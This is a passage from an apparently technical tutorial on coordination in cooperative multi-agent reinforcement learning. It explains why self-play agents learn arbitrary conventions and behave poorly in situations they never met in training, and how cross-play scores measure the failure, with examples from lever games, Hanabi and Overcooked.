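The relabelled policy always has the same expected return. Take any complete history τ and its relabelled version φ(τ). Each factor in the probability of τ under π equals the corresponding factor for φ(τ) under φ(π), the policy factors by the definition of φ(π) and the others because φ is a symmetry. The rewards along the two histories are equal too. Since φ pairs every history with exactly one other, the two sums over histories contain the same terms, so

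J(φ(π)) = J(π).

If π* is optimal, φ(π*) is therefore optimal as well. Either φ(π*) is the same policy, in which case π* respects the symmetry, or it is a different optimal policy, in which case π* breaks the symmetry. The proof requires applying the same φ to every agent's policy. In the cat-or-dog game, exchanging the signals only in Bob's policy lowers the return from 10 to −10.

Some copies are compatible with their original. Suppose Alice always reveals the pet. Exchanging "on" and "off" may change what Bob would do after a signal, but Alice never sends one, so the original Alice and the relabelled Bob still earn 7. Muglich and colleagues therefore say that a joint policy breaks a symmetry incompatibly only if its members score higher with each other than with members of the copy.

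Hanabi has far more symmetries. Its players build one stack of cards in each of five colours, and the rules treat all colours alike, so each of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations of the colours is a symmetry. The numbers on the cards are not interchangeable, because players must lay them in order. A joint policy that gives each colour hint a different private meaning has 120 equally good versions, and one that singles out one colour has five. Hu and colleagues found a pair of separately trained agents in which one hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took that hint to mean "play your second card".

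### The lever game and a game with a safe choice

Hu and colleagues' lever game reduces the problem to a single decision. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, once. If they pull the same lever, the team earns what that lever pays, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, the team earns nothing. With pₖ and qₖ for the players' probabilities of pulling lever k, and rₖ for its payoff,

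J = Σ pₖ × qₖ × rₖ, summed over the ten levers.

The maximum expected return is 1, and exactly nine joint policies reach it. In each, both players always pull the same 1-point lever. All 362,880 permutations of these nine levers are symmetries, but they produce only nine optima because always pulling lever 3, for example, remains the same policy however the other levers are shuffled. If the two players follow different optima, they pull different levers and the return is 0.

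Both players pulling the 0.9 lever is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets nothing. No other lever has a payoff of 0.9, so two strangers could identify it from the payoffs alone, and a training objective called other-play selects it for that reason. An exact maximiser of J never selects it, because its return of 0.9 is below the maximum of 1.

Forkel and colleagues use a game with three actions, in which both players choose once and at the same time:

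| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The return is highest when both players choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and it is −2 when one chooses 1 and the other chooses 2. The only nontrivial symmetry exchanges actions 1 and 2. Action 3 is safer than the 0.9 lever because it returns 1 whatever the partner does, whereas the 0.9 lever gives a reward only if the partner pulls it too.

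The expected return shows why self-play nevertheless moves away from the safe action. With p₁ and p₂ for one player's probabilities of actions 1 and 2, and q₁ and q₂ for the other's,

J = 1 + 2 × (p₁ − p₂) × (q₁ − q₂) − (p₁ + p₂) × (q₁ + q₂).

If each player gives actions 1 and 2 equal probability, the middle term is zero, and any use of these actions lowers the return. But if both players start at action 3 and move a small probability ε to action 1, the return rises to 1 + ε². If one moves it to action 1 and the other to action 2, the return falls to 1 − 3ε². Self-play partners adjust to each other during training, so they can settle on the same action and raise the return to 2, but partners who have never met have no chance to do this.

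### How a training run ends up at one optimum

π and φ(π) have the same expected return, so which one training reaches depends on something other than the objective. Suppose the learning algorithm treats all labels alike and any set of initial weights is as likely as its relabelled version. Then for every run that ends at π, there is an equally likely run that ends at φ(π).

In the lever game, the slope of J with respect to pₖ is rₖ × qₖ, so a small accidental lead grows until one lever has all the probability, as with the two signals in the cat-or-dog game. Hu and colleagues trained players with the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise, so the runs could differ only because of their starting policies. Across 30 seeds, self-play pairs earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with players from other runs. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine levers, two runs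 agree one time in nine.

In principle, a run could end at the 0.9 lever, which is a local optimum. If both players start by pulling it half the time and split the remaining probability equally among the other levers, its slope is 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for each of the others.

Muglich and colleagues note that biases in the initial weights or in the rewards can favour one copy over another. An algorithm that breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered lever also favours one copy. Its runs would all agree, but only if everyone had numbered the levers the same way.

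Treutlein and colleagues give the example of two robots that have to avoid colliding. They can pass safely if both swerve right or both swerve left. Self-play teaches them by chance to swerve right in some runs and left in others, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

### What a convention is

Swerving right is a convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the account of conventions in David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from coordination problems, such as two people whose phone call gets cut off. The call resumes only if one of them calls back and the other waits, and neither much minds who calls.

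The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if, in a situation that keeps recurring,

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that nearly all do;
- everyone would prefer that all conform to some incompatible alternative, provided that nearly all followed that one instead.

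All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

For Lewis, people can follow the same convention while doing different things. In the phone example, one person calls back and the other waits, but both can follow the rule that the original caller calls back. In the same way, Alice's signalling and Bob's guessing can belong to one convention.

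The clauses about expectations and knowledge are harder to apply to a trained network. An objection by the philosopher Tyler Burge, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a way to avoid this problem. Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one, yet still speak it by convention. In Burge's view, a practice is arbitrary if it arose by historical accident and people could have learned an incompatible one that did the same job with similar effort. This closely matches self-play, where another seed would have produced another code with the same amount of training.

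Researchers in machine learning usually define conventions by returns. *NestRL* (2026) calls every equilibrium a convention. This is simple but too broad, because it covers the sole equilibrium of a task that has only one, where no alternative exists. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, instead sort policies into groups by how well they work together. Their definition is for two-player tasks in which any policy can take either seat, and J(π, π′) is the return when one player follows π and the other π′. Two policies in the same convention must satisfy

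J(π, π′) ≥ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − ε,

and two policies in different conventions must satisfy

J(π, π′) ≤ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − δ, where δ is larger than ε.

Partners from the same convention lose at most a small margin ε compared with the weaker of their two self-play scores, and partners from different conventions lose at least δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, each of the ten levers has its own convention, which is to always pull that lever.

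The definition cannot place the policy of always playing the safe action, 3, in Forkel and colleagues' game. Always playing 1 and always playing 2 belong to different conventions. Always playing 3 earns 1 with either of them, the same as it earns with itself, so it cannot join one convention without being too compatible with the other. Nor can it form a third convention, because it would be too compatible with both. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies may not fall into neat groups. Their revised version of October 2026 drops the two margins and lets a policy belong to several conventions, but it requires only a "high" return between compatible policies and sets no threshold.

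For self-play, the useful part of these definitions is that a convention is a way of acting or signalling that works because the partner follows it too, and that another way would have worked as well or nearly as well.

### Choosing between equilibria

Game theorists call the choice among several equilibria the equilibrium selection problem. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often solve it using a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. In his best-known example, two friends have lost each other in New York and must each guess where the other will go. A famous landmark is a good choice, although the payoffs are the same for any place where they both turn up. Hu and colleagues point out that focal points usually come from labels that mean something to people with a shared background, rather than from the payoffs.

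John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a general theory for selecting an equilibrium from the structure of the game alone. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the selection does not depend on labels, so relabelling the game only relabels the solution. They note that computing this solution would be infeasible for large games.

A rule that ignores labels cannot distinguish lever 3 from lever 7, so it has to choose an equilibrium that every symmetry of the game leaves unchanged. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, but its return may be low. In Nash's matching game, it is the pair of coin tosses, which averages −4.5. In the lever game, one such equilibrium is for both players to pull one of the nine 1-point levers at random, which returns 1/9 on average. Another is for both to pull the 0.9 lever, which returns 0.9. The random seed determines which equilibrium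 self-play reaches, because self-play uses neither focal labels nor a rule that ignores labels.

### Hard cases for the word "arbitrary"

When a country first chose which side of the road to drive on, the choice was arbitrary, because either side worked equally well. Once its engineers have designed the cars, signs and junctions for driving on the right, driving on the left would work as well only if the whole road system were mirrored, which would be expensive. The convention doesn't cause trouble for newcomers, because traffic law states it publicly, and an arbitrary choice causes trouble only if the partner doesn't know what it was.

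Some equally good conventions are not connected by any symmetry. Muglich and colleagues' version of the cat-or-dog game gives 11 points for a correct "dog" and 0.01 for switching the light on, so exchanging the pets changes the rewards, and so does exchanging the signals. Yet if the pets are equally likely, each code switches the light on half the time, and both return 10.505. In another of their examples, two players can match on action 0 and earn 1 at once, or match on action 1 and earn 1 a step later. The actions lead to different states, so exchanging them is not a symmetry, but without discounting the totals are equal.

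Treutlein and colleagues' two-stage lever game has both kinds. Two players choose between two levers twice, earn 1 for each match and lose 1 for each mismatch, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If their first choices match, they can earn the full 2 points by both repeating that lever or both switching to the other one, but if only one of them switches, they earn 0 in total. Exchanging the levers turns "1, then 1" into "2, then 2", but it cannot turn repeating into switching. Adding small bonuses to remove every symmetry from a task therefore does not necessarily remove its conventions.

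A convention can also be better than its rivals. In Lewis's example, two people can meet at places worth 1.5, 1.2 or 1 to each of them. Meeting at any of these places is an equilibrium, and each could become a convention. If both partners maximise J and succeed, they will both go to the place worth 1.5, so that choice is less arbitrary than picking one of nine equal levers. Some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cailin O'Connor, who proposes an information-theoretic measure based on how likely each outcome is to emerge.

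One could apply this idea to training runs by computing the entropy of the conventions they learn, which is zero if all runs agree. Two equally likely codes give 1 bit, and nine equally likely levers give about 3.2 bits. If 95 runs in 100 learned one code and the other five learned its opposite, the entropy would be about 0.3 bits. Partners from different runs would then usually be compatible, even though the two codes are equally good.

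Labels that mean something to people cause the most trouble with human partners. Suppose Alice's two signals are the words "cat" and "dog" instead of a light. The transitions and rewards are unchanged, so swapping the words is still a symmetry, and about half of all self-play runs should learn to send "dog" for a cat. A person who replaced Bob after one of those runs would naturally take the word at face value and guess wrong every time, because the words are interchangeable in the task but not in the person's language. Sriraman and colleagues argue, however, that people do not always settle on the focal option and often follow habits from earlier interactions.

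### If the partner can learn the convention

A convention may not be a defect if the partner can learn it. People rely on conventions constantly, and skilled teams may rely on them more than others. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured this reliance in Hanabi. For each card played, it calculated the chance of failure for someone who took all hints literally, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. Agents trained to read hints literally failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted, and the most convention-reliant agents 21.7 points less often. For human players on a Hanabi website, the difference was 26.2 points. The measure is imperfect because a partner who simply hints at playable cards also lowers the failure rate. But the website's community publishes and teaches its conventions, so a newcomer can learn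 them before playing.

Partners can also establish a convention during play. Suppose two strangers play the two-lever game for many rounds, pulling at random until they match and then staying with that lever. On average they mismatch about once, which leaves them 2 points behind a perfect pair. Over 100 rounds they score about 98 out of 100, so the lack of a prior convention hardly matters. Over two rounds they average only 0.5 out of 2. Robots on a collision course may not get a second round, because a single mismatch can cause a crash.

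Ordinary self-play does not train agents to do this kind of learning, because by the end of training the partner already follows the convention, leaving nothing to learn. A new partner would have to do all the adapting, and it may be hard to tell what to adapt to. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* observes that drivers in an unfamiliar country may struggle to work out whether a convention is in operation at all. Even if both partners adapt, they can fail to coordinate. Two players who each respond to a mismatch by copying the other's last lever will swap levers forever. To avoid this, they must already share a convention for reaching agreement.

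## Situations the training partner never creates

A new partner may lead an agent into situations that never arose in training, and the expected return in self-play does not reward preparing for them.

To see why, take a joint policy π and a local history h̄ of agent i that never occurs when the team follows π. Let π′ be the same joint policy, except that agent i acts differently at h̄. Since J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × G(τ), it is enough to check the probability of each complete history τ:

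- If τ does not pass through h̄, the changed action probabilities are not among its factors, so P(τ | π′) = P(τ | π).
- If τ passes through h̄, the factors for the steps before h̄ already multiply to zero, because h̄ cannot occur under π. The change leaves these factors alone, since it only affects what happens from h̄ onwards. Both probabilities are therefore zero.

So J(π′) = J(π). The argument, applied to the first changed history along each τ, also covers changes at many unreached histories at once. If π maximises J, then π′ does too, whatever agent i does at h̄.

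### A wrong answer that costs nothing

In the cat-or-dog game, when Alice uses either of the two signalling codes, she never reveals the pet, so Bob's replies to seeing a cat or a dog don't affect the score. Bob has three possible replies to each pet, which gives nine combinations for each code. Therefore, 18 of the game's 1,296 deterministic joint policies earn the maximum of 10, but Bob would name both the cat and the dog correctly if he saw them in only two of those 18.

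Suppose Bob has learned the code perfectly but would say "dog" on seeing a cat and "cat" on seeing a dog. The team's self-play score is still 10, because his training partner never reveals the pet. Now he meets a new Alice who cannot know which code he uses and sensibly reveals the pet. The team loses 3 for the reveal and 10 for the wrong guess, so its return is −13, worse than the −10 it would get if the two used opposite codes. If Bob instead replied at random after the reveal, the average return would be (7 − 2 − 13)/3, or about −2.7, and Alice would have done better to bail out.

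Alice sent no signal, so Bob had none to misread. He could see the pet and did not need to know anything about Alice to name it.

### Telling the two failures apart

One test is to correct Bob's policy and check whether the self-play score changes. Correcting his reply to a visible cat does not lower that score. Reversing how he reads "on" and "off" would help him with an Alice who uses the opposite code, but it would ruin his score with his training partner.

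Whether one reply is right with every partner is a better test than whether Bob's reply can be fixed without lowering the self-play return. Suppose the light could also flash, but Bob's training partner never used this signal. Changing his reply to a flash would not lower the return, yet the right reply would depend on what the new partner meant by it.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, built a set of tests on this distinction. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. In the "state robustness" tests, the right action does not depend on the partner. For example, a dish the agent needs is lying on a counter. In the "agent robustness" tests, the right action does depend on the partner, who may be blocking the way and refusing to move. None of the agents they trained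 with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Their hand-designed planner scored 86% on state robustness and 95% on agent robustness.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) isolated the problem of untrained situations in a variant of the cat-or-dog game. Alice must press one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other. A Bob who follows this rule would succeed with every Alice, so the players don't need to agree on a code. But an Alice who has settled on one button for each pet lights only two bulbs, so Bob's replies to the others do not affect J. Ten pairs trained by self-play did well with each other but failed with new partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly in every pairing.

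The same researchers then measured how much of the failure in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. They let agents from ten separate runs play with each other, saved every tenth state, and started later self-play episodes from these saved states. The agents still trained only with their own partners. The table compares their scores with those of ordinary self-play agents. Cross-play is the average score when agents from different runs play together. The first three kitchens come from the original game, and the other three from a new version by Gessler and colleagues, in which the recipe changes and one cook may have to learn it from the other.

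| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Saved states: self-play | Saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |

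Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the failure in the original game. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring it shrank only from 118 to 71, so something else must matter there. The experiment may also overstate the effect a little, because all ten runs drew on the same pool of states, which could have made their policies more similar. In the two Grounded Coordination kitchens, where one cook has to signal the recipe to the other, most or all of the gap remained despite the extra states.

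Both failures can occur in the same episode. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, searched for a partner that would expose weaknesses in an Overcooked agent that scored 240 in self-play. They required the partner's policy to be a best response to some possible teammate, which rules out plain sabotage. With the partner they found, the agent scored 4.6. The agent expected both cooks to circle the kitchen clockwise, and the partner went the other way. The direction is a convention, but once the cooks stood face to face, each waiting for the other to move, stepping aside would have helped under either convention.

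### Acting rationally after a deviation

Planning theory has a way of requiring good behaviour at unreached histories. Oliehoek and colleagues define two optimal Q-functions, which give the expected future reward of an action at a given point in the episode. The first describes a particular optimal joint policy π*. If h is a joint history (everything all agents have seen and done so far) and a is a joint action, then

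Q(h, a) = R(h, a) + Σ P(o | h, a) × Q(h′, π*(h′)), summed over the joint observations o,

where h′ is h extended by a and o. This function also gives values for actions that π* never takes, but it assumes that the team follows π* afterwards, even where π* is foolish. With the Bob who misnames visible pets, it values revealing at −13. With a Bob who names them correctly, it values revealing at 7. Alice prefers signalling in both cases, so both functions belong to optimal policies.

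A single decision-maker can avoid this by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action everywhere. A team cannot do so directly, because Bob's best reply to "on" depends on when Alice sends it. The second Q-function therefore includes the past joint policy φ, meaning the rules that the agents have followed up to and including the present step:

Q(h, φ) = R(h, φ(h)) + Σ P(o | h, φ(h)) × Q(h′, φ⁺).

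φ⁺ extends φ with the best rule for the next step, given that the team has followed φ. If Alice uses either code, Bob's best rule is to decode her signal, and the value is 10. If she always reveals the pet, his best rule is to name it, and the value is 7. If she always signals "on", he learns nothing and should bail out, and the value is 1. The function therefore gives Bob a sensible reply to revealing, even though no optimal team reveals. Computing it is intractable for all but the smallest tasks, because the number of past joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

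In game theory, sequential rationality requires a strategy to be the best choice in every situation, including those that should never arise. One reason for this requirement is that players make mistakes. Another, which Oliehoek and colleagues take from Ken Binmore, is that players keep to an equilibrium because of what they expect to happen if they leave it. When players have private information, the requirement must also cover their beliefs. A sequential equilibrium therefore pairs a joint policy with beliefs about what has happened so far. Each action must be the best one given those beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the joint policy by the rules of probability wherever these apply.

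When Bob sees a cat, he can only believe that the pet is a cat, so sequential rationality requires him to name it correctly. This rules out 16 of the 18 optimal joint policies. The remaining two use different codes, and in both Bob names visible pets correctly. Sequential rationality therefore removes the wrong answers in situations Bob never met in training, but the two codes still clash.

Self-play also does not teach an agent how to notice a partner's mistake, a question that Oliehoek and colleagues set aside. Bob can see when Alice has revealed the pet, but if she sends "on" by accident, he sees an ordinary signal and guesses wrong.

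Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a related idea that builds the mistakes into the game. As *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) defines it, players must take every action in every situation with at least a small probability. One finds an equilibrium of this altered game, then lets the forced probabilities shrink to zero. The mistakes have to occur separately at each decision. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) points out that if players make mistakes only when choosing a complete plan in advance, the result may still contain bad replies in situations that expected play never reaches.

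Requiring trembling-hand perfection never lowers the best achievable return in a cooperative task. In each altered game, where agents are forced to make occasional mistakes, the joint policy with the highest return is an equilibrium, and its return approaches J* as the probability of those mistakes goes to zero. At least one maximiser of J is therefore trembling-hand perfect, but self-play may find a different one because all maximisers have the same J.

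### Does exploration cover the gap?

In practice, trained agents rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero, and they explore while learning, so Bob will see a few revealed pets. Suppose Alice reveals with probability ε, and Bob then names the pet correctly with probability c and wrongly otherwise. These episodes contribute ε × (20c − 13) to J, so the slope with respect to c is 20ε. If Alice picks her four actions equally often at the start of training, she reveals a quarter of the time and the slope is 5, so Bob will probably learn the right reply in this small game. Once Alice reveals only one time in a thousand, the slope is 0.02, and Bob will be slow to correct any remaining error.

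Longer tasks are harder to cover. If a situation arises only after three particular actions that each have a probability of 1%, it comes up about once in a million episodes. More randomness would make such situations more common, but it would also make the partners less reliable. Forkel and colleagues show this with a cat-or-dog game in which revealing the pet subtracts 8 from the return. If Bob then names the pet correctly, the return is 2, which is more than bailing out gives, but revealing is better on average only if Bob is right more than 95% of the time. When they trained agents with a bonus for random behaviour large enough to stop them from relying on a code, Alice learned to bail out.

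### Does generalisation cover it?

A neural network computes its replies to all histories from shared weights, so training in some situations also changes its behaviour in similar ones. This can work well. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained networks to infer hidden cards from the course of a Hanabi game. Networks trained on games by 6 or 12 different policies predicted the cards in a new policy's games nearly as well as a network trained on that policy. An agent in ordinary self-play, however, trains with only one partner.

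Generalisation is less dependable with a single partner. Bob's network in the button game could have learned to tell odd numbers from even ones, but self-play only required it to recognise two bulbs. Gessler and colleagues also played Overcooked with agents that other researchers had published. The agents could perform every step needed to make soup, but when a human player left plates on several counters, they sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

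### Off-Team Learning

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in Hanabi. It builds on off-belief learning, which trains a series of policies, each of which interprets past actions as if the policy one level below had taken them. This requires a belief model, a network that predicts the hidden cards. The belief model learns from games played by the lower policy, but training applies it to games played by the higher one. The mismatch is greatest at the first level, where the lower policy plays at random and scores close to zero, while the new policy reaches about 20 points in much longer games.

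Their first method trains the belief model on the situations that the higher policy reaches. As that policy plays, the method uses the belief model to sample what the hidden cards might have been, then simulates the next move with the lower policy. The model therefore learns what the lower policy's actions would mean in those situations. Cui and colleagues tested this in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three, where impossible guesses could corrupt the training data. The share of time steps at which the belief model produced a possible hand fell to 83% with the ordinary model but stayed above 99.5% with the new one. At the first level, agents from different runs scored 21.15 together, compared with 16.71 under the ordinary method.

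The second method does the same for the policy. The agent plays some training games with policies from neighbouring levels, so it meets situations that its own copy would not create. It still interprets past actions using the fixed lower policy, which stops it from simply picking up the other player's private conventions. In standard two-player Hanabi, the cross-play score of ordinary off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 on the third level and fell to 23.99 by the fifth. With both methods, the score reached 24.30, a record that Forkel and colleagues have since beaten.

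The gains with unrelated partners were smaller. Cui and colleagues added 3,200 recorded games by the intended partner to the training data. The average score with "rank bot", another trained agent, rose from 14.47 to 15.66, and the score with a bot that imitates human players rose from 16.19 to 16.64. Both differences are only about one and a half times their standard error, so chance could explain them. The agents did play a third unplayable card, which loses all points, 25% less often with the first partner and 29% less often with the second. They still scored about seven or eight points less with these partners than with agents trained by the same method. The added games may have covered too few situations, or the partners may have followed conventions that the agents could not interpret.

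### Partners who err or play badly

A partner who makes mistakes creates unfamiliar situations even if they follow the same conventions as the agent. Knott and colleagues included tests in which the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over the work. They found that starting training episodes from more varied states made agents more robust on their tests but lowered the agents' average reward in ordinary play. A developer who chose agents by average reward alone would have picked the less robust ones.

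Which mistakes an agent can handle may depend on more than the amount of randomness in its training. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tested agents in Overcooked with partners that sometimes took a fixed, useless action, such as always moving in one direction. It compared a standard method with two others, one that assumes players choose imperfectly and one that adds risk aversion. With unfamiliar partners, the method that assumed only imperfect choice did about as well as the standard one, and only the risk-averse agents did clearly better.

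Another approach is to disturb the partner during self-play. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) trains a robot to receive a parcel from a simulated partner. Rules that the robot never observes alter the partner's actions before they reach its hand. One rule delays the partner's first movement, so the robot has to cope with a partner who is late for no visible reason. In half of the episodes, the robot may also meet an earlier version of the partner. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) similarly includes half-trained partners to vary their skill.

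The stronger player can also create the unfamiliar situation. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using chess teams of two in which a coin toss before each move decides which teammate plays it. One teammate was Maia, a program that imitates weak human players. The other was either Leela, a very strong program trained by self-play, or a program designed to work with Maia. Leela chooses moves as if it will also play the team's next moves, so it may leave Maia in a position that only a strong player can handle.

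The best of the new programs looked two moves ahead and allowed for the chance that Maia would make them. Its team scored about 66% of the points against the team of Leela and Maia, although the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. It had the advantage of models of the other three players, which a program meeting a stranger would lack. A second program, which searched ahead using only Maia's judgement, scored 0.5% against Leela alone, but its team scored 60% in a variant where the strong player names a type of piece and Maia chooses the move.

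## Cross-play: measuring what the self-play score leaves out

Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations hurt performance when an agent plays with a partner from outside its own training run. Self-play never samples such pairings, so researchers train several teams separately and then exchange members between them. The expected return of these mixed teams is the cross-play score.

### Exchanging partners between teams

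Take two joint policies for a two-player task, π = (π₁, π₂) and π′ = (π′₁, π′₂). There are two ways to mix them, and the cross-play score averages both:

XP(π, π′) = ½ × [ J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂) ]

Both terms matter when the players have different roles. In the cat-or-dog game, suppose the first team uses the code in which "on" means cat, and its Bob names the pet correctly whenever Alice reveals it. In the second team, Alice always reveals the pet, and Bob bails out after any signal. The first Alice earns 1 with the second Bob, and the second Alice earns 7 with the first Bob, so the cross-play score is their average, 4. In self-play, the first team earns 10 and the second earns 7.

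For n agents, Forkel and colleagues take n joint policies and form teams with exactly one member from each. If φ is an ordering of the n runs, then

XP = the average over all orderings φ of J(π₁ from run φ(1), π₂ from run φ(2), …, πₙ from run φ(n)).

There are six such teams with three players and 120 with five, and no two members of a team have trained together. This average does not measure how well a single newcomer plays with four agents from one run, which is a different task.

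### The cross-play matrix

Researchers usually record the returns for all pairings of S training runs in an S × S table called the cross-play matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. The S diagonal entries are self-play scores, and the other S(S − 1) entries are scores for mixed teams. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the average of the diagonal entries minus the average of the others.

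The matrix holds more information than the two averages. The ten cat-or-dog teams described earlier averaged roughly 0 across all pairings, but no single pairing had a return near 0. Sorting those runs by code would split the matrix into blocks of 10s and blocks of −10s.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used an earlier version of the matrix, called "joint policy correlation". The paper added up the two players' rewards and divided the gap by the diagonal average to get a proportional loss. In a simple game where the players could see almost everything, agents lost 34.2% of their reward when paired with a partner from another seed. In two other games they lost nothing, presumably because those games did not require coordination.

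Dividing the gap between self-play and cross-play by the self-play average makes tasks with different reward scales easier to compare, but the result changes if a constant is added to every payoff. In Forkel and colleagues' three-action game, self-play averages 2 and cross-play averages 0, a loss of 100%. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the problem and the gap of 2 unchanged, but the loss falls to 2/12, or about 17%.

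### What the gap measures

Treutlein and colleagues describe a learning algorithm mathematically as a function that takes in a task and returns a probability distribution over joint policies. Each training run draws one joint policy from this distribution, L. The average self-play and cross-play scores are then

SP(L) = E[ J(π₁, π₂) ], where π is one draw from L,

XP(L) = E[ J(π₁, π′₂) ], where π and π′ are two independent draws from L.

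Each player's policy has the same distribution in both lines. The lines differ only in whether the two policies come from the same draw, so SP(L) − XP(L) is the team's average gain from sharing a training run.

The lever game shows where this gain comes from. Its return is the sum of pₖ × qₖ × rₖ over the levers, where pₖ and qₖ are the players' probabilities of pulling lever k and rₖ is its payoff. The probabilities now vary from run to run. Self-play averages the product pₖqₖ, whereas cross-play multiplies the average of pₖ by the average of qₖ. Subtracting one from the other gives

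SP(L) − XP(L) = Σ rₖ × Cov(pₖ, qₖ), summed over the ten levers.

The covariance is positive if a run that makes one player favour lever k tends to make the other favour it too.

In longer tasks, the same reasoning applies to complete plans for an episode. A player from a random run behaves like one fixed player who randomises before the episode, so XP(L) is itself the expected return of a single joint policy, in which each agent picks a run independently. In self-play, both agents always pick the same run, as if they had seen the same coin toss. The gap between the self-play score and XP(L) is the expected return they gain from sharing that coin toss.

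Cross-play cannot exceed J*, the most that any pairing of agents can earn. If every run reaches this maximum, then SP(L) = J* and the gap cannot be negative. In that case, the gap is zero only if every pairing that the algorithm can produce also earns J*, because any pairing that earned less would pull the average below J*.

The gap can be negative when runs fall short of the maximum. Suppose half of all runs produce the earlier cat-or-dog team with a careless Bob, who errs one time in ten, and the other half produce the team with an equally careless Alice instead. Both teams use the same code and score 8 in self-play. If Alice and Bob are drawn independently from these runs, a quarter of the pairs have two perfect players and score 10, a quarter have two careless players and score 6.4, and the remaining half have one of each and score 8. The cross-play average is 8.1, slightly higher than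 the self-play score.

### Two games worked out

Self-play runs that maximise J settle on one of the nine 1-point levers in the lever game, and on action 1 or action 2 in the three-action game. The table compares these runs with two alternatives, on the assumption that the outcomes in each game are equally likely.

| Game | What the runs learn | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
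| Lever game | one of the nine 1-point levers, equally often | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Lever game | always the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lever game | a random lever each time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three-action game | action 1 or action 2, equally often | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Three-action game | always action 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-action game | a random action each time | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

In the lever game, one algorithm scores 0.1 lower than another in self-play but 0.79 higher in cross-play. In the three-action game, one algorithm scores 1 lower than another in self-play but 1 higher in cross-play. Ranking the algorithms by self-play score alone therefore gives the wrong order when agents will play with unfamiliar partners.

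The gap alone is no better, because random play also has a gap of zero. It helps to split cross-play's shortfall from the maximum into two parts:

J* − XP(L) = [ J* − SP(L) ] + [ SP(L) − XP(L) ]

The first bracket is what the runs lose even with their own partners, and the second is the gap. Making agents worse can shrink the second bracket while the first grows. Hu and colleagues report Hanabi agents that scored 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play, out of a possible 25. Forkel and colleagues found a training setting in which both scores were 10.07. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for Yokai, a cooperative memory game with face-down cards, that have no gap because their agents learned nothing useful and scored 0.0 in both self-play and cross-play.

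### Which strangers?

The partner in a cross-play test may differ from the agent's training partner in a small way or a large one. Four kinds of test are common:

- Between seeds, both agents come from the same code with the same settings, and only the random seed differs.
- Between implementations, both agents come from the same algorithm, but different programmers have turned its description into code, or one programmer has varied the details.
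- Between algorithms, the agents share the task and perhaps nothing else.
- With people, the partner may have never trained on the task at all, but brings language and habits from elsewhere. Human-proxy bots, programs that learn from records of human play, often stand in for them.

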